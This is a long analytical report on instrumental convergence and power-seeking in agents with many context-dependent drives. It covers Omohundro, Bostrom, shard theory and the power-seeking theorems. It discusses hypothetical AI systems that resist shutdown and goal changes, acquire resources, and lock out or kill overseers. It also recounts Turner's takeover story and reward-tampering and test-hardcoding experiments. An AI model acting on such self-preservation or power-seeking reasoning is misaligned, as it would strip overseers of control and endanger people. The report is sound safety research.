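# Instrumental convergence for agents without a single final goal

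## The argument from varied goals to common means

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to use the same means, such as staying in existence, gathering resources and gaining power. The claim comes from writing on the risks of artificial intelligence, but it applies to agents in general. The reasoning behind it is familiar from ordinary planning. For example, a person who wants to found a school and a person who wants to sail round the world would both benefit from having money.

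A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to get something else. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, imagine an AI system whose final goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Money would be an instrumental goal for it, since money pays for research assistants and for computers that search for proofs. In this debate, power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and money is one form of it. Instrumental convergence is the idea that a wide range of final goals share the same useful means.

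If agents with different goals tend to need the same means, an observer can predict something about an agent without knowing what it wants. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Instrumental convergence* describes a traveller who lands on a distant planet and finds giant metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables. The traveller cannot tell whether the builders made cars or computers, but can guess that they were making something, because almost any large project has to move energy around.

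Predictions of this kind usually assume an agent with one settled final goal. People and animals do not seem much like that, and nobody has shown that AI systems must be. The question is therefore how much of these predictions still holds when an agent has many motives, some weak, some easily satisfied, and some active only occasionally.

### The chess robot

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) gave an early and influential version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, using the example of a chess-playing robot. Omohundro (2013) develops the example more fully in *Rational agents have universal drives*. The robot has a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, and this number rises with the games the robot wins against good players. The robot takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the action's possible outcomes,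 weighted by their probabilities.

The chess robot's utility function has no term for survival. But the robot can't win games while unplugged, so futures in which someone unplugs it score very low, and it acts to prevent them. If the roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, the robot has a reason to kill him, since the function puts no negative weight on murder. It resists an engineer who wants it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. It improves its own search algorithms, because doing so once improves its play for as long as it runs. It also robs banks to get money for chess books and tutors.

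Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) found the word misleading because it suggests a psychological urge of the kind that willpower sometimes resists. He points out that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, though filing one serves most people's goals. For that reason, this report uses "drive" from here on to mean one motive among several, which favours some options over others with a certain strength. Hunger is a drive in this sense. The chess robot's resistance to the off switch is not, because it is only a conclusion the robot draws from its one goal.

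### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom turned the argument into a general thesis. He holds that several means would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, and he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The range of goals is very wide because he also holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. He lists five convergent means and, for each, mentions circumstances in which the reason for pursuing it no longer applies.

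| Means | Why it serves most goals | Where the reason lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can act for its goal later | The goal does not reach into the future, or a copy could do the work |
| Keeping its final goals unchanged | An agent is more likely to serve its present goal later if it still has that goal | Others reward a visible change of goals, or part of the goal costs more to store than it is worth |
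| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better choices | Reliable advice is on hand, or learning costs more than it returns |
| Better technology | The same inputs yield more of what the agent values | The agent foresees no use for the technology, or developing it costs too much |
| Resource acquisition | Matter, energy, space and time can serve almost any goal | Acquisition is expensive, or rivals hold everything within reach |

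Of the five instrumental goals, resource acquisition could extend an agent's activity the furthest. Bostrom argues that even an agent that cared only about its home planet would have reason to harvest resources elsewhere, since it could use them to build defences around the planet and computers to plan how to use it. This holds if expansion takes few resources, and he expects it to take very few for a superintelligence without rivals, because one self-reproducing probe could begin the settlement of much of the observable universe. He allows that acquisition may not be worthwhile for agents that lack such technology or have competitors of similar strength.

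The assumption of a single goal sits in the phrase "the agent's goal". Arbital makes it explicit. Let *U* be the agent's utility function and let a policy π be a complete plan of action. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility:

$$\pi_U = \underset{\pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi]$$

A class of policies *X*, such as all those that involve acquiring resources, is convergent if, for most utility functions, the best policy is in *X*. Arbital suggests 90% as an arbitrary threshold for "most", over utility functions that a short computer program can express. In this definition, everything the agent does follows from its utility function *U*, so the definition does not cover an agent without one.

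The single final goal that the argument requires can include any number of things. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro grants that realistic situations involve conflicting goals, and asks what happens if a robot should play both chess and checkers. He answers that a utility function weighs the two against each other. A single final goal, in the argument's sense, is therefore a single settled scale for weighing everything the agent cares about.

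Omohundro also gives a reason to expect agents to develop such a scale. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using up time and energy without ever improving its position by its own standards, and others can exploit it. A self-improving system would want to remove such weaknesses. Bostrom sees less pressure in the related case of incoherent beliefs. An agent with such beliefs could lose money to a clever bookmaker, but one that expects to meet no clever bookmakers, or that never bets, gains little by making its beliefs coherent. The pressure on an agent to adopt a single scale thus depends on its environment and how much its inconsistencies harm it.

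### Useful to have, worth pursuing

In his thesis, Bostrom infers what an agent will do from what would help it. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, and David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separate the two parts of this inference. The value claim is that having power would help most agents, and the pursuit claim is that most agents will act to get it.

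The value claim is easy to establish. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, then of course it is useful, and Gallow remarks that free birthday candles are useful in the same way. The pursuit claim also depends on what an agent must give up to gain power. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him with his projects, but he is not likely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take to make it, and he might well fail. Arbital defends the thesis but makes much the same concession, noting that a $20,000 plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but that is no reason to buy it when someone else sells one for $400.

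Defenders sometimes reply that gaining power would have only small drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small has already assumed something about the agent's desires. This seems a little too quick, because a machine that can do in a minute what takes a person a year gives up less of whatever else it might have done with the time, and that is true for a great many desires. But Thorstad's best example depends on another kind of drawback, which skill does not reduce.

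Money serves many of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. Since the example rules out prison, only his own values count against the robbery, and they would count against it just as much if he were cleverer. He admits that he sometimes bends his scruples, but he will not abandon them, even for a great gain.

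Unlike the chess robot, Thorstad does not rob the bank, because some of his goals concern the people he would harm and those goals are strong. The number of goals cannot be the whole explanation, since a robot that loved chess, checkers and stamp collecting would have three reasons to rob the bank. A single utility function with enough weight on fairness would also keep Thorstad from robbing it, and Omohundro's own remedy for the chess robot is to add prosocial terms of this sort. Having more goals does make it more likely that at least one of them will count against a given grab for power.

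Even the pursuit claim doesn't specify how much power an agent will seek. Thorstad uses the name Catastrophic Goal Pursuit for the stronger claim that many intelligent agents would pursue such means so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Most people want a salary, but few rob banks and almost nobody seeks control of the world, partly because the prospect does not appeal to them. Yet the argument that AI poses an existential risk through power-seeking, which Thorstad takes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, depends on this strongest claim.

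Thorstad describes two kinds of agent for which the claim might hold. One gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. The other values some goal so highly that the amount of it the agent could achieve outweighs that harm. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea has an undesirable goal, but it fits neither description.

Defenders of the argument can fairly say that they never offered a forecast. Arbital presents convergence as true of most possible agents, though designers might deliberately avert it in a particular case. But as Bales and colleagues observe, whether a means is useful for most goals matters less than whether it is useful for the goals that future systems actually have. Those goals may be unusual in content, structure, or both.

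### Ways to lack a single final goal

Spelled out, the argument for pursuit has five steps:

1. The agent has a final goal that ranks the outcomes open to it.
2. More power would let it reach higher-ranked outcomes, however much power it already has.
3. The goal is at work when a chance to gain power comes up.
4. The benefit is large enough, and arrives soon enough, to repay the effort.
5. Nothing else the agent wants outweighs the benefit.

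An agent can fail to have a single, determinate, ever-hungry goal in several ways, and each puts pressure on a different step.

Thorstad's case involves competing goals, which cast doubt on the assumption that nothing outweighs the usefulness of power. They don't make power less useful, and may even make it more useful, since money helps with most of the things he wants.

A satiable drive stops favouring more of its object beyond a set level, which challenges the assumption that extra power always helps. According to Arbital, an agent will use every joule of energy it can get if, for every plan, there is a better plan that uses one more joule. Someone who wants a quart of milk does not seem to meet this condition. Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would be irrational for this agent because it would delay the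 delivery.

The result in this example, though, depends largely on the agent's hurry, because a limited goal does not by itself limit what an agent takes. Bostrom considers an agent that is in no hurry and wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that all of them meet the specification, and then to check again. Each check adds less than the one before. But as long as acquiring resources has no downside for the agent and no other action has a higher expected utility, it keeps checking and acquiring more.

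Other drives are weak or short-sighted. The argument for self-preservation assumes a goal that extends some way into the future, and an agent that cares only about the next minute has little reason to try to survive the next year. Bostrom also notes that a superintelligence might not invest in new technology if it has a very high discount rate, meaning that it strongly prefers sooner rewards to later ones. Yet he shows that discounting does not always stop expansion. The resources that a probe would gather a hundred million years from now are worth almost nothing to the agent today, but the cost of launching it then is discounted by the same factor. Discounting therefore weighs against projects whose costs come long before their rewards, and matters much less when the two come close together.

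Some motives are active only in certain contexts. In shard theory, an account of how learning shapes motivation, a shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active only in contexts like those in which it was reinforced. An agent made up of shards might protect its work while it is working but not think to protect it at other times. The relevant motive may then be inactive when a chance to gain power comes up.

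The machine in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* is an extreme case. It destroys blue objects, and a simple rule, "see blue, fire laser", would produce that behaviour. A machine that follows this rule has no reason to reduce the amount of blue in other ways, such as by buying up paint factories. Yet anyone who watched it would conclude that its goal is to reduce the amount of blue in the world. The machine might conclude the same if it were intelligent but could learn about itself only by watching its own actions.

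In the last group, the agent may have no single, complete ranking of its options. Preferences are incomplete if they leave some pairs of options unranked, so that the agent neither prefers one option nor regards the two as equally good. They are indeterminate if several different rankings fit the facts about the agent equally well. In both cases the problem lies in the agent's preferences, not in an observer's ignorance of them. In Gallow's formal model, nobody knows the agent's desires, but the agent has a definite desire function, and ideal rationality determines how it acts on that function. An agent with incomplete or indeterminate preferences may have no such function, and "the best policy" may not refer to anything.

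Systems with no goals at all are the extreme case. Bales and colleagues note that the thesis presupposes goals of some kind, and that the researcher Eric Drexler thinks advanced AI could work without them.

### What an assessor has to ask

Real agents mix these conditions. A person has competing drives and gaps in their preferences. Several of the drives can be fully satisfied, and most are short-sighted some of the time. To judge whether such an agent will seek power, an assessor has to answer a series of questions in order, because the later ones have no clear meaning until the earlier ones are answered.

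1. Which drives move the agent, how strongly, and in which contexts?
2. Does any general theorem about power-seeking apply to an agent like that, or do the theorems assume a single reward or desire function that it lacks?
3. Does any of its drives go on favouring more without limit, or leave it with a use for spare resources once the drive is satisfied?
4. Are the drives that favour power strong and far-sighted enough to pay for it, counting the cost to the agent's other drives?
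5. Where its preferences have gaps or allow several rankings, do all the rankings favour power, or only some?
6. Will the drives stay separate, or will training, reflection or the threat of exploitation merge them into one scale?
7. Do animals and machines whose motives resemble the agent's in fact accumulate more than they need?

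## Describing a system moved by many drives

An assessor needs a way to describe an agent's drives before asking whether they favour power. The three main options lead to different forecasts of what the agent will do when its circumstances change.

The simplest is a single utility function, like the chess robot's. The next description keeps the drives apart. Each drive *i* gives option *a* a score *v<sub>i</sub>(a)*, and a fixed weight *w<sub>i</sub>* sets how much that drive counts:

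$$V(a) = \sum_i w_i\, v_i(a)$$

An agent that fits this description has many drives but still ranks outcomes on a single scale, because the total is a utility function. Listing the drives separately helps when something affects only one of them. If we know how much a robot cares about chess and how much it cares about checkers, we can guess what it will do when the chess club closes. Adding the drives together is only accurate if each one's contribution is independent of the others, which is not always true, since a right shoe is worth far more to someone who already has the left one.

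In the third description, the weights change with the context *c*:

$$\text{value of option } a \text{ in context } c = \sum_i w_i(c)\, v_i(a)$$

The context includes the agent's surroundings and its own state, such as whether it is hungry or what it is thinking about. A drive that is inactive in a given context has a weight of zero there.

### A choice that the agent pays to undo

Suppose a translator has to book a desk for Friday in a shared office. She can choose a closed booth or a place at the common table, and she has two drives, one for quiet and one for company. In the mornings, when she has deadlines ahead, quiet has a weight of 0.8 and company 0.2. By the afternoon she has been alone for hours, and the weights are reversed.

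| Option | Quiet score | Company score | Value in the morning | Value in the afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booth | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Common table | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The office charges a fee for changing a booking, which takes one point off both scores and therefore off the total in either context. On Monday morning she books the booth. That afternoon the table is worth 8 − 1 = 7 to her after the fee and the booth only 2, so she pays to switch. On Tuesday morning the booth is worth 7 after the fee and the table 2, so she pays to switch back. She now has the booking she started with but has paid two fees, so she is worse off by the standard of either drive.

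There is nothing wrong with liking quiet in the morning and company in the afternoon. She would happily spend Friday morning in the booth and Friday afternoon at the table. She loses money because her choice for Friday depends on her weights at the time of booking, even though Friday is the same day whenever she books.

The reversal cannot happen if her weights stay constant, whatever their values. With a fee *f*, she switches from booth to table only if *V*(table) − *f* > *V*(booth), and she switches back only if *V*(booth) − *f* > *V*(table). Adding the two inequalities gives −2*f* > 0, which is impossible for any positive fee. This assumes that she learns nothing new about Friday between the two switches. If she hears that a noisy visitor will be at the table, the scores change, and she can sensibly change her mind with the same weights.

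Small shifts in the weights don't cause reversals either. If quiet has weight *w* and company has weight 1 − *w*, the booth's advantage is 10(2*w* − 1). She will pay to move to the booth only if *w* is above 0.55, and to the table only if it is below 0.45. While *w* stays between those values, she never pays to switch, and a fixed-weight sum describes her well enough.

The formula also shows a case where context makes no difference to power-seeking. If every drive gives an option that brings more power a higher score than one that doesn't, the first option has the higher total whenever at least one drive is active, because weights are never negative. An assessor can then predict the choice without knowing the weights. But if even one drive counts against power, as Thorstad's concern for fairness does, the choice depends on the weights at the moment the chance comes up, and a scruple that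 is strong on average will not restrain the agent if it is inactive then.

### Why training might produce drives of this kind

Shard theory explains how a trained agent might come to fit the third description. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set it out in 2022, and it started as a theory of people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of someone whose brain produces reward when a friend smiles. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that came before the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or to tell a joke, making them more influential in similar situations. The podcast AXRP (2023), introducing an interview with Pope, described shard theory as a perspective on AI that looks for similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime.

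In reinforcement learning, the relevant kind of AI training, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward. The training algorithm adjusts the program's neural network to make actions that led to high reward more likely. If the trained program's goal were to get reward, as one might suppose, a single utility function would describe the program, and its designers could read that function off the training code.

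Turner rejects this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He imagines someone who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that were active at the time, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. Even if the robot later works out what the button does, it has no particular motive to press it, because training has strengthened its thoughts about trash rather than about the button.

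Turner argues that training need not produce agents that want reward just because it selects for agents that get a lot of it. Evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that want fitness for its own sake. He adds that selecting for reward also selects for everything that goes along with it. If an agent gets reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that seek red objects just as much as agents that seek reward.

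Turner limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust an agent's tendencies to act, without having it plan inside a learned model of its environment. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. De Font Reaulx describes the underlying puzzle as how reward can be both simple enough to supply the signals for learning and something of basic value that the agent tries to achieve. Turner accepts that reward supplies the signals but rejects the idea that it is what the agent tries to achieve.

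Turner has since withdrawn part of his case. He had argued that an agent would acquire other motives before it had any concept of reward, much as children care about their friends before they hear of dopamine. But language models learn about reward during pretraining, when they are trained to predict text, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reward-seeking thoughts from the start. He now thinks it more likely than he did in 2022 that a system will pursue reward for its own sake, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce such a system.

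Turner's main evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its language model Claude step by step towards modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that the model had no strong urge to tamper, but tampering is only one way to pursue reward. When a model writes the expected answers to a test directly into its code, he classes this as finding an unintended solution to the task, not as wanting reward. He admits that nobody can reliably test why a model acted as it did, since different motives can produce the same behaviour. An assessor can therefore safely conclude only that the reward function does not by itself reveal what the agent wants, though reward may be one of the things it wants.

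### Contexts and bids

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner describes how a shard could form. Trainers reward a robot for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects. The easiest change to the network is something like "if there is a diamond nearby, move towards it". Later rewards extend this rule to more situations and connect it to the robot's ability to plan.

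A mature shard would be a large collection of such rules. Turner pictures a person's liking for candy as a few thousand of them. One makes the person grab any candy in the centre of view, and another makes getting candy a goal when the person is hungry, low on sugar and already considering a plan that would make candy available. Someone who lost a few of these rules would still like candy.

The agent proposes a rough plan, predicts its consequences and then revises the plan. Active shards "bid" for or against plans according to those predictions, so a diamond shard bids more for a plan that leads to more diamonds. In *ML Interpretation Shard Theory*, Beren (2022) describes shards in machine learning terms as loosely connected parts of a network, each of which produces some behaviour that earned reward in the past, and says that those active at a given moment compete. The overview *Shard Theory*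 suggests that shards in large networks could be intelligent enough for negotiation to be a good model of how they interact.

In the formula, *w<sub>i</sub>(c)* would stand for how active a shard is in context *c*, and *v<sub>i</sub>(a)* for its bid. Turner might not accept this simplification. He treats an agent's policy as a function from mental contexts to actions, with shards as parts of that function. A shard need not rank all of its possible outputs or assign them numbers, so he considers it a "type error" to talk of maximising one's candy value. The formula fits a shard that compares the consequences of plans better than it fits a reflex such as salivating at the word "candy".

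### What shard theory predicts about power

In Turner's diamond story, an AI with many context-bound drives still seeks power, as the chess robot does. By the end, it has taken over server farms around the world and is preparing to kill everyone. Turner warns that he made up many of the details and that the story is not his best guess at how people will build general AI. But it shows what one of the theory's founders considered plausible.

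The robot in the story seeks power for two reasons. The first is instrumental, since more power means more diamonds. The second develops during training, when the robot practises tasks ranging from simulated chess to difficult mazes. Ways of gaining power help with many of these tasks, so training strengthens them until the robot has a power-seeking shard and wants power for its own sake.

These motives lead to different predictions. If power is only an instrumental goal, the agent should stop gathering it once it no longer helps to produce diamonds. An agent with a power-seeking shard may keep gathering power in any situation that resembles the ones where doing so helped in training. Having many drives therefore doesn't by itself protect against power-seeking, because an agent can learn to want power as one more drive and may then seek more of it than its other goals call for.

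In Turner's account, the shards for acquiring diamonds and for power are active in most situations, and the game-playing shard is active when a video game is nearby. A weak shard for human approval is active mainly around people in the original training setting. On these assumptions, the approval shard, which is the one most likely to restrain the robot, would lose influence as the robot moved away from that setting, while the power shard would not.

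Drives that depend on context can give an agent another reason to seek control. Turner describes a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he stays in a particular vacation home. If he knows this, he will stay away. Similarly, the robot in the diamond story worries that a new setting could make its power-seeking shard too influential, or that further training could weaken its interest in diamonds. So it limits how active each shard can become and arranges to revert to an earlier version of itself if its values drift. Turner also quotes Pope's remark that an AI that did not care about reward would probably still want to control the reward button, so that nobody could change its values in ways it would not endorse. This is Bostrom's instrumental goal of keeping one's final goals unchanged, applied to an agent with several of them.

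In Turner's story, one shard comes to dominate in most situations because he designed the training so that a diamond was present at every reward. An agent trained on a mixture of unrelated tasks might have no such shard. But his reason for expecting a power-seeking shard doesn't depend on diamonds, and a more varied set of tasks would, if anything, strengthen it. His argument is weak where it moves from chess and mazes to server farms. A habit of keeping one's options open in a maze may or may not extend to seizing computers, and the story includes no experiment that tests this.

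### Is the theory precise enough to be wrong?

In an online exchange with Turner, Victoria Krakovna, who with János Kramár proved a theorem about power-seeking in trained agents, said that she knew what kind of object a utility function was but not what a shard was. It could be a policy, a utility function restricted to one context, or something else. Without exact definitions, she did not know what shard theory claimed or predicted. Turner's critics in the exchange added that nothing he had written ruled out treating shards as subagents, each with its own utility function that switches on in certain contexts. If so, it is hard to tell how much shard theory differs from the view it was supposed to replace.

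Turner agreed that the theory needed more precision, but said it could still make testable predictions, and gave one of his own as an example. Researchers had trained a neural network to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese, which during training was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Before he saw how the network behaved when the cheese was elsewhere, Turner predicted that it would tend to head for the top right and search for cheese more strongly once there. He reported that the results fitted this prediction well.

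Turner contrasted his forecast with the assumption that the network had learned some reward function consistent with its training. That assumption gives almost no guidance about what the network will do in a new maze, because countless functions fit the training, including one that rewards the mouse only for standing in the new maze's bottom-left square. The critics replied that the observed behaviour could still be optimal for some reward function. Turner accepted this, but said that one can nearly always find such a function after the fact. The researchers on the maze project had sketched a candidate, in which the mouse values being near the top right, gets a fixed bonus for reaching the cheese and discounts future rewards. They thought it deserved a careful test but doubted that it would pass.

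The maze result answers the objection that shard theory can't make predictions, but it does less to answer Krakovna's question. The theory has no rule for working out how strongly the corner and the cheese will each influence the agent in a new maze, so two people could accept everything Turner has written about shards and still disagree about this.

The difficulty is greater with power. Krakovna guessed that power would be useful for most of the contextual goals a system might have, but she saw no way to make this more precise. One way is to consider the case in which every drive favours power, but this requires each drive to score the options, which Turner is unwilling to assume.

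More recent opinion is also divided. One reply in *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* grants that shard theory describes fairly well how people usually work and how current language models make decisions. But it calls the theory dangerously incomplete as a model of people and of future general AI built on language models.

### How a wrong description shows itself

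An assessor can choose between the three descriptions without settling the dispute over shards, because each description fails in a recognisable way.

If a single utility function is the wrong description, the agent will be less persistent than the assessor expects. It will ignore an easy route to its supposed goal, as the blue-minimizing machine ignores paint factories, or it will give up resources to undo its own choice when it has learned nothing new. The assessor can always make the utility function fit by adding an exception for each failure, but a growing list of exceptions that don't help predict the next case is a sign that the description is wrong.

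A fixed-weight sum gets trade-offs wrong. Anyone who watched the translator only in the mornings would conclude that quiet matters four times as much to her as company, and would wrongly expect her to refuse the common table in the afternoon. Unlike ordinary noise, these errors depend on the context, so the same forecast succeeds every morning and fails every afternoon.

The opposite mistake, using context-dependent weights to describe an agent that has one steady goal, could be dangerous. Suppose an AI system collects passwords during programming tasks but has never done so elsewhere. An assessor might decide that programming triggers the habit and move the system to office work to stop it. But if the system was collecting passwords to serve a lasting goal, it will look for other kinds of access in its new job.

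Context-dependent weights also make it too easy to explain a failure away, since the assessor can always say that some unnoticed feature of the context changed the weights. To prevent this, the assessor can fix the contexts and weights using one set of observations and then forecast another, roughly as Turner did with the maze. The translator's case suggests a simple test in which the assessor offers the agent the same choice in two contexts, charges a small fee for changing it, and gives no new information in between. If the agent pays to switch and then pays to switch back, its weights are not constant. If it never switches, the assessor has learned only about those two contexts, and the weights may still be very different when the agent has a real chance to gain power.

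## Applying theorems about most reward functions

An assessor who cannot measure an agent's drives might still hope to learn from theorems what most agents would do in its place. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves the best known of these theorems, which shows that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to stay switched on and keep options open. Its lead author, Alexander Turner, later helped to found shard theory.

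A reward function assigns a number to each state of an environment, and a way of acting is optimal for that function if no other would accumulate more reward. The theorems are about most reward functions rather than most agents. They apply to an agent with many drives only if those drives together form a reward function and that function is typical.

### Visits, rewards and power

The setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The next state depends only on the current state and the action taken.

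Suppose a robot stands at a fork in a corridor. A switch on the left would shut it down permanently. A hall on the right has doors to a library, a workshop and a garden, and the robot stays forever in whichever one it enters.

A reward *t* steps from now counts γ<sup>*t*</sup> times as much as the same reward now, where γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is close to 1, the robot hardly discounts the future. With γ at 0.9, a robot that shuts down makes one visit to the fork and then 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 discounted visits to the shutdown state. A robot that heads for the library makes one visit to the fork, then 0.9 discounted visits to the hall and 8.1 to the library. Multiplying the discounted visits to each state by the reward there and adding the results gives the value of a plan. The optimal value of a state is the value of the best plan starting there.

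Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power in a state by averaging the state's optimal value over many reward functions *R*, which stand for the many goals it might have, with two adjustments:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front rescales the total, which would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1, to something like an average reward per step.

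Suppose we draw each state's reward independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The shutdown state then has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The hall has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws, because a robot in the hall can pick the room with the highest reward.

### Three reward functions in four

These figures depend on the probability distribution used to draw the rewards. If it put all the reward in the shutdown state, for example, that state would have the most power. To avoid choosing a distribution, Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its relabelled versions, which assign the same rewards to different states.

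If a robot barely discounts future rewards, only the place where it ends up matters. With rewards of 9 for shutdown, 5 for the library, 2 for the workshop and 1 for the garden, shutting down is optimal. Swapping the 9 with any of the other three numbers means shutting down is no longer optimal. There are 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four places, and shutdown gets the 9 in 6 of them. Avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other 18, or three in four.

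The fraction is the same if the four rewards are drawn independently from any single continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero and each place is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown has it one time in four. With *n* lasting places other than shutdown, the share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown is *n*/(*n* + 1).

Turner and colleagues used this method to prove two general results. The first is about power. If the options open from one state include a relabelled copy of those open from another, then at least as many relabellings give the first state more power as give it less. The second is about an agent choosing between two actions, where the agent can reach the regions they lead to only by that choice. If the first action's region has options that include a relabelled copy of those in the second's, then the first action is optimal for at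 least as many relabellings as the second.

The copies must also match in timing, but in the robot's corridor they don't, because entering a room takes one step longer than shutting down. Another version of the theorem, for agents that care only about their long-run average reward, compares only the places where they can end up, so the extra step doesn't matter. This version also implies that a Pac-Man player would avoid immediate death under most reward functions, including ones that look nothing like the game's usual score.

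The 2019 paper proved only that the larger set of options would not lose such a vote, and conjectured that a much larger set would win by a proportionate margin. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proved the conjecture, which gives the figure of *n*/(*n* + 1).

The three-in-four figure holds only for a patient robot. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, as before, the share of reward functions that favour the hall is 1/2 + γ/4. A robot that cares only about the next step (γ = 0) compares the hall with the switch and is equally likely to prefer either. The share is 62.5% at γ = 0.5 and approaches 75% as γ approaches 1.

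The result on choice does not follow trivially from the result on power. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route leads to more power than another, 3/4 against 2/3, but the route to less power is optimal for two thirds of reward functions.

### What several drives do to the count

Suppose the robot has several drives with fixed weights, and its reward for each state is their weighted sum. If each drive's rewards are drawn independently and from the same distribution for every state, the totals are also independent and have the same distribution for every state. Shutdown is still as likely as each of the other three states to have the highest total, so avoiding it is still optimal three times in four. A robot with ten drives of this kind is exactly as likely to avoid the switch as a robot with one, so the number of drives alone gives no reason to expect restraint.

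An aversion that all the agents share is another matter. Suppose that to reach the hall the robot has to lock its engineer out of the building, and that every robot dislikes being in a building with the engineer locked out. This takes a fixed amount off the reward for the library, the workshop and the garden, for as long as the robot stays there. With rewards otherwise spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a robot that hardly discounts, the share that avoids shutdown falls quickly:

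| Size of the shared aversion | Share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 27% |
| 0.75 | 8% |

The theorem remains true because three quarters of the relabelled versions of each reward function still favour staying on. But that three quarters includes versions that attach the aversion to being shut down instead of to locking out the engineer, and by assumption no robot has such values.

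An aversion to an act restrains a sufficiently patient agent only if the agent continues to dislike having done it. If the robot disliked only the moment of turning the key, the penalty would apply to a single step in the hall, and a sufficiently patient robot would accept it in order to stay in the library forever.

Having many drives can make a shared aversion more effective. The average of sixteen independent, equally weighted drives varies only a quarter as much between states as one drive does, because their highs and lows tend to cancel out. The rooms then differ less in reward, so an aversion of a given size outweighs more of those differences. This holds only if the aversion keeps its full strength as other drives are added, which it doesn't if it is averaged in as one of the sixteen.

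An older theorem gives a threshold for how strong an aversion would have to be. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modelled a universe divided into regions, and an agent whose total utility is the sum of its utilities from each region. Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest utility the agent could get from a given region. If resources from that region would let the agent gain more than Δ elsewhere, every optimal plan involves taking some of them.

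In their toy universe, the agent values bits set to 1, and it can destroy a bit to get the energy to change another. It will destroy a bit worth 1 if the energy lets it turn on a bit worth 2 somewhere else. An agent with an aversion of limited strength will thus act against that aversion if the gain is large enough.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier paper than the one discussed above, replies that the outcome of this model depends on the weights. If the region where people live has a large weight, the agent moves resources into it, and he thinks designers could easily make the weight large. He is right that the outcome depends on the weights, but too optimistic about how easily designers could set them. They could choose the weights if they wrote down the agent's utility function, but when they train an agent, they influence the weights only indirectly,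 through the rewards.

### When the weights change with context

Drives whose weights depend on context may not add up to any single reward function. The translator paid two fees and ended with the desk she had first booked. That isn't optimal under any reward function that depends only on Friday's desk and her money and increases with money. An observer can still fit a reward function to her choices by adding a reward for holding a booth booking each morning and a table booking each afternoon. But the theorem would then be about agents that want bookings for their own sake, while she wanted them only to have a place to sit.

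Turner and Tadepalli offer a possible way round this, since their theorem does not require agents to be optimal. It covers any retargetable way of choosing. Roughly, a way of choosing is retargetable if, whenever the agent's settings lead it to choose from a small set of outcomes, some fixed relabelling of those settings would lead it to choose from a larger set instead. If *n* different relabellings do this, and never produce the same settings twice, the agent chooses from the larger set under at least *n* times as many settings as from the smaller.

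Many imperfect choosers pass this test, including an agent that always picks the worst outcome and one that usually picks good outcomes but makes random mistakes. A satisficer, which picks at random among outcomes above some threshold, also passes, though in this case the result is weaker than it sounds. In the paper's example, Pac-Man can be eaten by a ghost or escape to one of two fruits. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the threshold is 3. Pac-Man is certain to escape in two of the six arrangements, but in the other four, death is as likely as escape.

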